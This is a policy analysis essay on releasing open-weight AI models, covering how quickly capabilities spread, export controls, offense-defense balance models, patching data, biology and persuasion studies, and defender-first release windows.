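The conversion relies on Commey's assumption that the chance of an arrival is constant over time. At a rate of 3 a year, the first arrival has a 22 percent chance of coming within a month and a 5 percent chance of taking more than a year. Real lags probably vary less, because a laboratory needs a minimum time to train a model and will usually publish within a year or so of its rivals. The formula would then overstate the likelihood of both very short and very long waits.

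It also treats an average over days as an average over capabilities. Epoch's four-month average includes days when an aging open model was falling further behind the frontier. The delay before open models gain a particular skill, such as writing a working exploit, could be quite different.

Above all, the lag between a closed model's release and the publication of comparable weights does not measure how long a given group needs to get the capability. The developer had the model before releasing it, and a thief might have had it then too. A sophisticated adversary may get the capability privately before comparable weights are published, while a volunteer may need months more after publication to obtain the hardware.

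The law can delay defenders further. The National Law Review warns American companies that using a Chinese model can break export rules, depending on how they use it. A cautious hospital may therefore wait for an American open model, while a criminal group downloads the Chinese one the day it is released.

If foreign releases are the fastest route for everyone, adversaries gain little from their private routes. Suppose open releases reach both groups at a rate of 3 a year, and adversaries also have distillation and theft at a combined rate of 0.45 a year, as in the earlier example. Adversaries then wait 3.5 months on average and defenders wait 4, a difference of about half a month, compared with four and a half months under Commey's baseline rates. With foreign releases this frequent, differences between the groups would come mostly from what happens after publication, when each has to get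 the model running.

### A model that people can download but not run

Few people who can download a model as large as K3 can run it. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

Commey models the time needed to arrange hardware as a delay between publication and use. A group gets the capability when the delay ends or when it finds a substitute, whichever comes first. If defenders need six months to arrange hardware and adversaries need none, then three months after a release, defenders have gained nothing from it and adversaries have gained 0.79 of the capability. Without the delay, defenders would have gained 0.84. A hardware delay can therefore reverse which group a release helps more, at least at first.

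People without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run an open model, often cheaply. AISI estimated that a run of its attack simulation using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its real costs may have differed.

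A hosting company can see an attacker's traffic and close the account. But many companies can host the same open model, so an attacker can try another if one turns them away. Complete privacy requires controlling the hardware, which favors states and large criminal groups.

Small models remove much of this obstacle. *Small models, big threats* (2026) defines low-compute models as having fewer than 30 billion parameters and notes that people can increasingly run them on cheap hardware, partly by storing each parameter with less precision. At K3's ratio of file size to parameters, a 30-billion-parameter model would take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good personal computer. The paper calls the spread of capabilities into such small systems "model compression" and argues that it complicates safety rules that focus on models trained with a lot of compute.

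A volunteer or an opportunistic attacker may have to wait until a small model has the capability. Epoch's four-month figure does not include this extra time, which could be long for some tasks. AISI's results suggest that long attacks are harder for open models to match than narrow tasks, and the same may be true for small models.

### Why cheaper training helps both followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities spread even when nobody steals or publishes anything. Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as better chips lower the price of compute and better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

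Falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given level. The performance effect is that everybody gets more performance for the same money. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level halves every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in three years, so many more organizations could build it. But a developer that still spent $100 million would by then get a model that would cost $800 million to train today.

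The largest developers can therefore stay ahead while older capabilities spread. In a summary of the paper *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz write that falling costs help large investors maintain their leads. The paper recommends that the largest developers test new models for dangerous capabilities and share information about them, since these developers will usually encounter such capabilities first. Governments would meanwhile prepare for those capabilities to become widely available.

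How much a developer's lead protects against misuse depends on the threat. Its better model may help it detect attacks by people with older ones, in which case the lead matters. But if an older model is already good enough to help someone make a dangerous virus, the danger begins once others can afford to train a model that capable, however far ahead the leading developer is. Withholding weights can delay this but cannot prevent it if training keeps getting cheaper and nothing else restricts who may train a model.

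### What one developer or one country can delay

A single developer can delay others only to the extent that its model exceeds what they can already get. If a comparable open model exists, withholding a model delays almost nobody who can run the open one. If the developer is well ahead, it can expect to delay others by roughly the measured lag, and perhaps longer after a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview's.

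A government has more ways to slow the spread, starting with controls on chip exports. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that smuggling has undermined enforcement and that a policy centered on hardware no longer fits how AI systems gain their capabilities. At the time, Congress was considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips stay in permitted locations.

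The controls may have had more effect since then. Chinese laboratories had been renting chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on this. Citing Reuters, it says that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly postponed releases as a result. But the US government also allowed Nvidia to make some sales to China in the same period, so its policy has not only tightened. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

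Chip controls that slow a model's development may also make its developer more likely to release the weights openly. Webster points out that a Chinese startup with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, and the startup still gains attention, investors and recruits.

Rules on testing have limited reach. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives the same threshold and cites Epoch's estimate that the largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. Federal evaluators at CAISI tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but only after the weights were public,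 when testing could warn defenders but not keep the weights from anyone.

An American licensing system for model weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building speech protections into any such system. Even if the courts upheld licensing, foreign developers could still publish their weights because the rules would bind only American ones.

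The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered on the European market, wherever their developers are based. It exempts open models from some duties, such as providing technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

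This threshold is barely low enough to cover some Chinese models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, slightly under the limit, but the estimate could easily be off by more than the difference. Even above the threshold, the Act does not forbid publication. Europe can fine a developer that does business there, but it has much less power over one that only uploads a file, and none over copies that people have already downloaded.

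### China's undecided course

Most of the leading open models come from China, so how well any limit works depends heavily on Beijing. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for stronger awareness of risk. Webster concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance the two. It clearly had the power to stop releases, but had allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already monitors online life closely, but he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might.

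On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. ChinaTalk reports that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking. No Chinese model had met the first condition by October 20, but four, including K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. The third condition is vague because the draft doesn't name a ranking, and a model could qualify on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

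The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size and ranking conditions as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. That scope would exclude some models that ChinaTalk's reading includes.

The effect on open releases is hard to predict. Weights that are already public are exempt. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry also promised automatic licensing for exports that involve open-source development, which could proceed once the company had registered. The rule could amount to little more than paperwork, or it could let officials stop a particular release. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is signaling it can stop the flow of models if it chooses.

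Companies had to begin registering exports immediately, before the rules were final. The registration form asks about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The draft did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing K3.1 Pro around the beginning of November, and it may temporarily speed up some releases, since ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules take effect.

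The Commerce Department's June order cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models, whereas China's draft export controls cover weights but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as Shivam explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. If Beijing enforced the draft strictly, Chinese developers would move toward hosted access, and foreign users would depend on services that China could monitor or switch off.

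### What a coordinated limit would change

Suppose that people who rely on published weights get foreign releases at a rate of 2 a year and domestic releases at 0.5 a year. Sophisticated adversaries have both routes, plus theft and other private routes at a combined rate of 0.5 a year. With these invented numbers, we can compare the average waits when different parties withhold.

| Who withholds | Sophisticated adversaries | People who rely on published weights |
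|---|---|---|
| One developer | 4 months | 4.8 months |
| All developers in its country | 4.8 months | 6 months |
| All developers in all countries | 24 months | No end while the limit holds |

A limit in one country delays each group by about a month, because most releases come from abroad. A coordinated limit has a much larger effect and changes who waits longest. Opportunistic attackers lose their only route, but so do defenders who cannot get hosted access. Sophisticated adversaries still have private routes, so the gap between them and excluded defenders grows. Two years is probably an overestimate of how long adversaries would wait, since they would put more effort into theft once the open route had closed.

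The participants would have to agree on what to limit. Existing training-compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and a developer can design a model to stay just below a limit on compute or parameters. A test of dangerous capabilities would be harder to evade in this way, but the governments would have to trust each other's results. A single country that kept publishing would undo most of the delay, because with foreign releases back at 2 a year, adversaries would again wait less than five months.

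Falling training costs would gradually make the agreement harder to keep. At first it would need to bind perhaps a dozen laboratories in a few countries. If those costs kept halving each year, hundreds of organizations could eventually afford to build the same model, and any of them could publish it.

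## Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more

The damage a widely available capability does depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares the harm the capability lets attackers do with the harm it lets defenders prevent. Commey's model represents this balance partly by the capability's usefulness to each group. Commey chose those values for illustration, so an analyst needs evidence from other sources.

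*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of "offense-defense balance", including the incentive to attack, the amount each side spends and the extent of the damage. The paper argues that it may not be useful to ask which side the balance favors, since the goal is to shift it toward defense either way. A release decision should depend on the change the release causes, because a release can help defenders more than attackers even where attackers still have the advantage.

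### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research does more to protect against misuse than to enable it. Their answer depends on several factors:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves;
- whether each side can absorb the knowledge and apply it;
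- how many more people would work on a defense because of the publication;
- whether an effective fix exists at all;
- how quickly and cheaply the fix can spread to everyone who needs it.

Research papers are of little use to people without the skill to build a system from them. Publishing weights therefore helps unskilled attackers and defenders more than publishing the underlying research would.

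Much of the optimism about openness comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first, then publishes the details after the maker has had time to write a patch, or update that removes the flaw. Publication puts pressure on the maker and shows users that they need to update. Publishing often favors defense because one company can write the patch and send it to every copy of the program over the internet.

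Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed these norms without checking that the same conditions hold. AI can exploit weaknesses outside software, such as people's readiness to trust a familiar voice, which no software update can fix. Viruses exploit the human body, where the nearest thing to a patch is a vaccine. Locks are in between, since a manufacturer can design a better lock fairly quickly, but someone has to replace every old one by hand. At the far end, publishing a design for a nuclear bomb would barely help anyone survive one.

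Publishing a model's weights also differs from publishing a report of a flaw. Defenders learn from the report exactly what to repair. Both sides can use the model to look for flaws, but it protects a system only if a defender runs it on that system and acts on the results.

### Why growing ability can favor attackers first and defenders later

If a release makes both sides better at finding flaws, it may seem that the effects should cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that they need not. They model attackers and defenders who search the same software for "zero days", meaning flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. If the software has N flaws, and attackers find A of them while defenders find D, the expected number of zero days is:

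A × (N − D) / N

When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, this first favors offense and then defense. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws and both sides find the same number. If each finds 10, attackers have 9 zero days on average, because the two sides rarely find the same flaw. If each finds 50, attackers have 25. But if each finds 90, attackers have only 9, and if each finds all 100, they have none.

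Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, an attack on any one point fails if the defender has fully covered that point. Second, the defender can cover every point with enough investment. Third, if the defender invests less than that, attackers will probably find a gap. Fourth, the overall attack fails if it fails at every point, but does real damage if it succeeds at even one. Ground invasions can meet these conditions too, since an army large enough to hold an entire border leaves no gap to attack.

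In missile defense, the advantage probably does not shift to the defender as both sides fire more missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the missile it targets, and every missile that gets past hits the defender's ship. If both sides fire 10, one missile hits on average, and if both fire 100, ten do. The defender would need to fill the air with interceptors to reverse this trend, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They leave pathogens and phishing (tricking people into giving access) to future work.

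A variant of the software case gives the chance that attackers have at least one zero day. Let each side independently find each of 100 flaws with probability p. For any one flaw, the chance that attackers find it and defenders miss it is p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Average number of zero days | Chance of at least one |
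|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average number of zero days falls by 96 percent, but attackers still have a 63 percent chance of having at least one. If a single flaw is enough to get in, defenders need to find almost all of them before they are much safer. Larger systems are even harder to protect. With 1,000 flaws, attackers have the same 63 percent chance even at p = 0.999.

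The table understates how well defenders do because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which they think automated tools might make more likely. Open weights could have this effect, because both sides could search with the same model. In the extreme case where that model always finds the same 50 flaws, attackers would have no zero days if defenders had run it on their own software first.

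When attackers and defenders have little ability to find flaws, they find few of the same ones. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws does little to disarm them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when investment is low. They also mention a long, and in their view inconclusive, debate about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more.

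### What happens when patches take time

The calculation leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, the fact that some flaws are useless to an attacker, and the two sides' usually unequal resources. The most important omission is the time defenders need to install patches. In the table, a flaw stops being a danger as soon as a defender finds it, but in practice it stays dangerous on every machine that nobody has updated.

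CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of security flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that in 2025, 35 percent of instances of these flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, counting each vulnerable copy on a machine as one instance. The data comes from Qualys, the security company Abbasi writes for, which supplied patching data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches.

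Suppose that when defenders find a flaw, they patch any given machine in time with probability s. Attackers can then use a flaw on that machine with probability p(1 − sp). If s is 0.65, roughly Abbasi's figure after four weeks, attackers can use about 34 of the 100 flaws when p is 0.5 and about 35 when p is 0.999. The number peaks at 38, when p is about 0.77, and falls only slightly after that. Near-perfect discovery cut the average number of zero days to 0.1, but it barely helps the defender when patching is this incomplete.

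If s is below one half, the number of usable flaws rises all the way to p = 1. So in this simple model, better flaw-finding on both sides can eventually favor defense only if defenders install more than half of their patches in time. An analyst judging whether a cyber-capable model is safe to publish should look closely at patching speed, which has little to do with the model itself.

### Cyber: how fast attackers exploit and defenders patch

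Attackers have become much faster by some measures. Google's security researchers estimate the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack using the flaw it fixes. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business, puts it at about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average about a week before the patch was released.

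Other figures look less alarming. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the company found first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23 percent of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

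These measurements do not contradict each other. Google counts from the patch, while VulnCheck counts from publication. Google also reports a mean, which can fall below zero if attackers exploited a few flaws long before their patches, while VulnCheck reports a median and includes many old flaws. About 30 percent of the 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Even instant patching comes too late for the first victims of a flaw that attackers use before publication, but installing patches sooner could have protected people from the other three-quarters.

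Defenders are patching more slowly overall. SecurityWeek (2026) reports from Verizon's data that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. Organizations fully patched 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 percent the year before. CyberScoop reports that attackers began by exploiting a flaw in 31 percent of breaches with a known cause in the year to October 2025, up from 20 percent.

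Abbasi's median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it looks much better than 43 days, but it starts from detection and does not require an organization to have patched everything. The median held steady in 2025, while vulnerable instances grew from 69 million to 527 million over four years. On this account, defenders worked as fast as before but had far more to do. Qualys sells tools that automate patching, so its recommendation that defenders automate deserves some caution, but the evidence that their workload grew does not depend on that recommendation.

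A model that helps software makers find more flaws could add to this workload. Attackers can also study each patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on systems that have not installed the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game model of release timing, points out that attackers can now turn a patch into an attack in hours, when it used to take days or weeks. Finding more flaws therefore helps people whose browsers and phones update automatically, but may briefly harm organizations that take weeks to update.

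*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organizations that lag in this way. Big technology companies will pay for the best defenses, and some of the benefit reaches their customers, such as businesses that run on Google's infrastructure. But many of those businesses also use software they wrote themselves, which nobody else will check or patch. The same capability can therefore make a large cloud provider safer and a regional hospital less safe.

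There is little direct evidence so far of how AI has changed the balance between attackers and defenders. VulnCheck counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools and saw evidence of exploitation for 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. The company's rate for flaws in general is similar, at 1.4 percent, which suggests that AI tools have not yet given attackers a large number of usable flaws. But the count includes only flaws that someone reported, and attackers who find flaws with AI have no reason to disclose how they found them.

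Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. A VulnCheck researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned toward an advantage for offense, at least in the short term, and adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in important systems. Unreliability is a bigger problem for defenders because a bank cannot install patches that break its software nine times in ten, whereas an attacker can still use a tool that fails that often.

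Kutscher does not think AI directly caused breaches in 2025, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. However, nearly all the patching data ends in 2025, before the jump in cyber capability that AISI observed in April 2026. The data describes the conditions into which a powerful open model would be released, but provides little evidence of how the model would change them.

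### Biology: a laboratory trial and slow countermeasures

In biology, attackers have to do physical work, and the best evidence on whether AI helps with it is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code.

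Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the whole process, or about four people and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, but chance could explain that gap. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

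This result contrasts with the March 2026 trial described earlier, in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on questions about biosecurity. Good answers evidently do not make a beginner competent in the laboratory. But so few participants finished that this trial could have missed a real effect on completion, and models have improved since mid-2025. Like the March trial, it compared AI with the internet alone, not with existing models. It also tested only novices, not people who already have laboratories and training, such as those in state programs. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

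Defenders face slow steps of their own. They have to identify the disease, design a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. AI can help most with the design, which is not always the slowest step. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, so a better AI model could have saved at most a few days of design time. American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December.

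Attackers also choose which agent to use, and defenders have to respond to it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable protein-prediction model may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent made with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, which is thin support for such an important claim.

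Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions help explain why biology differs from software. A program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can in principle find them all, but they can hardly prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen. Screening DNA orders, filtering indoor air and wearing good masks come closer to full coverage because they work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. These defenses depend little on whether the public can download a model, so they make a release less dangerous but give defenders little reason to want one.

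Defenders are also easier to identify in biology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few laboratories and companies develop vaccines, and a developer could check who they are and give them hosted access. Cyber defenders include thousands of volunteers and small organizations that no developer could realistically vet. Withholding weights therefore impedes defense less in biology than in cybersecurity, though it still hinders researchers whom a provider overlooks or refuses.

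### Persuasion: what would count as defense

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and Oxford researchers, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations make the finding more convincing than a survey of opinions would, because giving costs people money. They also show why offense and defense are hard to separate here. A charity that raises more money isn't attacking anyone, but the same skill could serve a vaccination campaign, a political party or a fraudster. Whether a use counts as an attack depends on whether the message is honest and whose interests it serves. An analyst has to decide which uses are attacks before asking whether a release favors attackers, and people will disagree about many political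 uses.

Defense against manipulation could take several forms. Someone could argue back, which may work in an election where both parties have the same model and compete for the same voters, but a fraudster talks to a victim in private, where no opponent can reply. People could become more skeptical of everyone, but then they would also reject true and useful messages. A person's own AI assistant could check claims and warn of manipulation, if the person uses one and trusts it. Banks, phone companies and social networks could also block the message or the payment.

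Experience with phishing suggests that the last approach can work, at least for a while. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6 percent of intrusions in 2025 as automated controls improved. Attackers turned to the telephone, and voice phishing rose to 11 percent. Some call a company's IT help desk and talk the staff into letting them past the extra login checks. Email filters could not stop this because the conversation does not pass through them. A model that persuades well in live conversation is most useful in this kind of attack.

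The study does not show how much harm an open model would add. Besides a persuasive model, a fraudster needs phone numbers, a believable identity and a way to collect the money, and a propagandist needs an audience. Existing models may already persuade well enough for most frauds. If the model were hosted instead, the provider might at least notice one customer holding thousands of similar conversations.

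### From having a capability to using it

In all three domains, people who have a model still need other resources to cause or prevent harm with it. These include the money, knowledge and infrastructure in Zhang's classification of attackers. The slowest step in the process often limits how much a better model helps.

Suppose a software maker needs 10 days to write a patch and its customers need another 43 to install it. A model that halves the writing time cuts the total by only 9 percent, from 53 days to 48. If an attacker needs 10 days to build an attack and can use it immediately, the same speedup cuts the attacker's total by half. The model helps equally with both jobs, but the attacker gains more because the patch still has to be installed. If customers' machines updated themselves overnight, the software maker would save almost as large a share of its time as the attacker.

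The table sets out what each side still needs once it has a capable model.

| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers still need | an unpatched system they can reach | materials, a laboratory and practical skill | an audience and a believable identity |
| Defenders still need | time to test and install patches | trials, factories and distribution | a way to recognize and interrupt the attack |
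| Time for a fix to spread | days to months | months to years | no general fix |

Even if each side's access stays the same, conversion can change whether a release favors attackers or defenders. With Commey's baseline rates, a release adds 0.50 of a capability for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries after a year. If defenders in cyber convert 40 percent of their gain into protection and adversaries convert 30 percent of theirs into harm, defenders come out ahead by 0.20 to 0.12. Suppose that in biology, laboratory obstacles hold adversaries to 10 percent, while slow trials and factories hold defenders to 5 percent. Adversaries then come out ahead by 0.04 to 0.03.

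These conversion rates are invented, and a unit of harm in biology could be vastly larger than one in cyber because a pathogen can spread on its own. The laboratory trial is reassuring about how often novices would succeed, but it doesn't measure how much harm a success would cause, and a capability that rarely succeeds is still unsafe if one success could kill a great many people.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more can also vary within a domain. A model especially good at finding flaws in source code helps the people who maintain that code, because they can fix the flaws. One especially good at breaking into old equipment mostly helps attackers, because the manufacturer may no longer issue patches. A developer's list of risks would count both as cyber capabilities.

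The same weights contain all of these capabilities, so a developer usually cannot release one without the others and has to make a single decision about the whole model. Even a large gain for cyber defenders may not justify release if the model also substantially increases what a capable biological attacker can do. If the model is weak in biology, or if equally capable open models already exist, the gain for cyber defenders can be enough to justify release.

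## Giving defenders the model first: when a head start works

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a model before anyone can download its weights. It resembles the practice in computer security of telling a software maker about a flaw before publishing the details. In 2008, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled how long to delay publication. In their model, which Landolt and colleagues summarize, a coordinator sets the publication date and the software maker decides when to ship a patch. A limited delay is best, because immediate publication reveals the flaw to attackers before a patch exists, while never publishing gives the maker little reason to hurry. The usual deadline is now 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

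According to Landolt and colleagues, such a delay protects people when three conditions hold: attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker patches it before they discover it, and users install the patch before attackers can use it to work out an attack. Capable AI models make all three conditions less likely to hold, because they let many people easily find the same flaw and quickly work out what a patch repairs.

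Defenders who receive a model instead of a report still have to find the flaws, in software from thousands of makers. But if the developer announces the release date in advance, that deadline could put useful pressure on defenders too.

### A race between a patch and an attack

Landolt and colleagues describe the release of a model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. It lasts 48 rounds of one week each and works as follows:

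1. The developer commits to a window. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker has only the previous one until the window ends. A window of zero weeks is an immediate public release. The developer can also keep the new model from both sides.
2. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Customers then take nine weeks to install it, in line with data on how long software companies need to fix flaws.
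3. The attacker has to detect the flaw and build an exploit, which is a working attack on it. Once a patch is out, the attacker can study the patch instead.
4. An attacker with an exploit can use it every week, but does less damage as more customers install the patch.

Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its model. For example, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, has a 26 percent chance of building an exploit in a given week, so that step takes just under four weeks on average (1/0.26). The table shows the average time each side needs for one flaw, found by adding up the steps at the paper's rates. It leaves out the attacker's option of studying a patch.

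| Model each side uses | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both use o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Both use Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Both use Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Attacker uses Opus 4.6, defender uses Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

With the two oldest models, the defender finishes slightly sooner despite having more steps, because each step is more likely to succeed. From Opus 4.5 onward, the attacker finishes first, and with Mythos Preview the gap is three weeks. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of building an exploit nearly doubled, from 14 to 26 percent, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose by less than a third. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender is ahead again by about a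 week and a half, but that is a small lead because a patch protects few people on the day it ships.

When both sides had the same model in the full game, attacks became more frequent as the models improved, rising from a frequency of 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. But the defender's total loss fell slightly, from 13.8 units to 13.2, where a unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw nobody has patched.

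Giving defenders Mythos Preview first cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, the same frequency as when both sides had GPT-4o. The best head start was 24 weeks when the software had two flaws and 12 weeks when it had one, presumably because the defender can take only one step a week and needs longer to deal with two flaws.

The attacker in the game also benefited when customers installed patches slowly. With slow customers and two flaws, it got up to 54 percent of its exploits by studying patches. It got none this way once customers installed everything within about two weeks. Of the rates for individual steps, those for testing and writing patches most affected the attacker's success. A developer that helps defenders test patches may therefore do more good than one that only gives them extra weeks with the model.

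### How much rests on the assumptions

Nobody has measured the weekly rates. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and judge each chance of success from benchmark results. To test the result, the researchers drew new rates 150 times for each change of model, within the range of the experts' disagreement. A window came out best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. But five roles played by one model can all make the same mistake, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

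The 24-week figure is less well supported than the finding that some window helps. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a week's delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of costs and chose one that made the best window neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost would shorten the best window. They also point out that a developer weighs its own cost of waiting, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. The game has at most three flaws, while defenders in a real window may find thousands, with many teams working on them at once.

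Unlike real defenders, the defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which helps it decide what to patch first. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that the ranking of policies still holds because the benefit comes from having the better model. That is a reasonable argument that a window helps, but the estimated benefit could still be too large. In the other direction, their attacker loses nothing by attacking and so attacks more often than a real one would.

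The game's most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can get a better model only from the developer's release, and so cannot improve during the window. A 24-week window gives 24 weeks of protection only if the attacker finds no substitute before it ends.

### The chance of finishing in time

Commey brings substitutes into the calculation. A window succeeds in this model if the selected defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders complete their deployment, λ the attackers' substitution rate and τ the length of the window in years. If both rates are constant, the probability of success is:

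μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window had no end. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative value for μ is 2.5 a year, so a deployment takes 4.8 months on average.

The table gives the probability for several windows. The last column replaces the constant substitution rate with a substitute that arrives at exactly five months.

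| Length of window | λ = 0.95 a year | λ = 3 a year | Substitute at exactly 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 5 months | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 12 months | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No end | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

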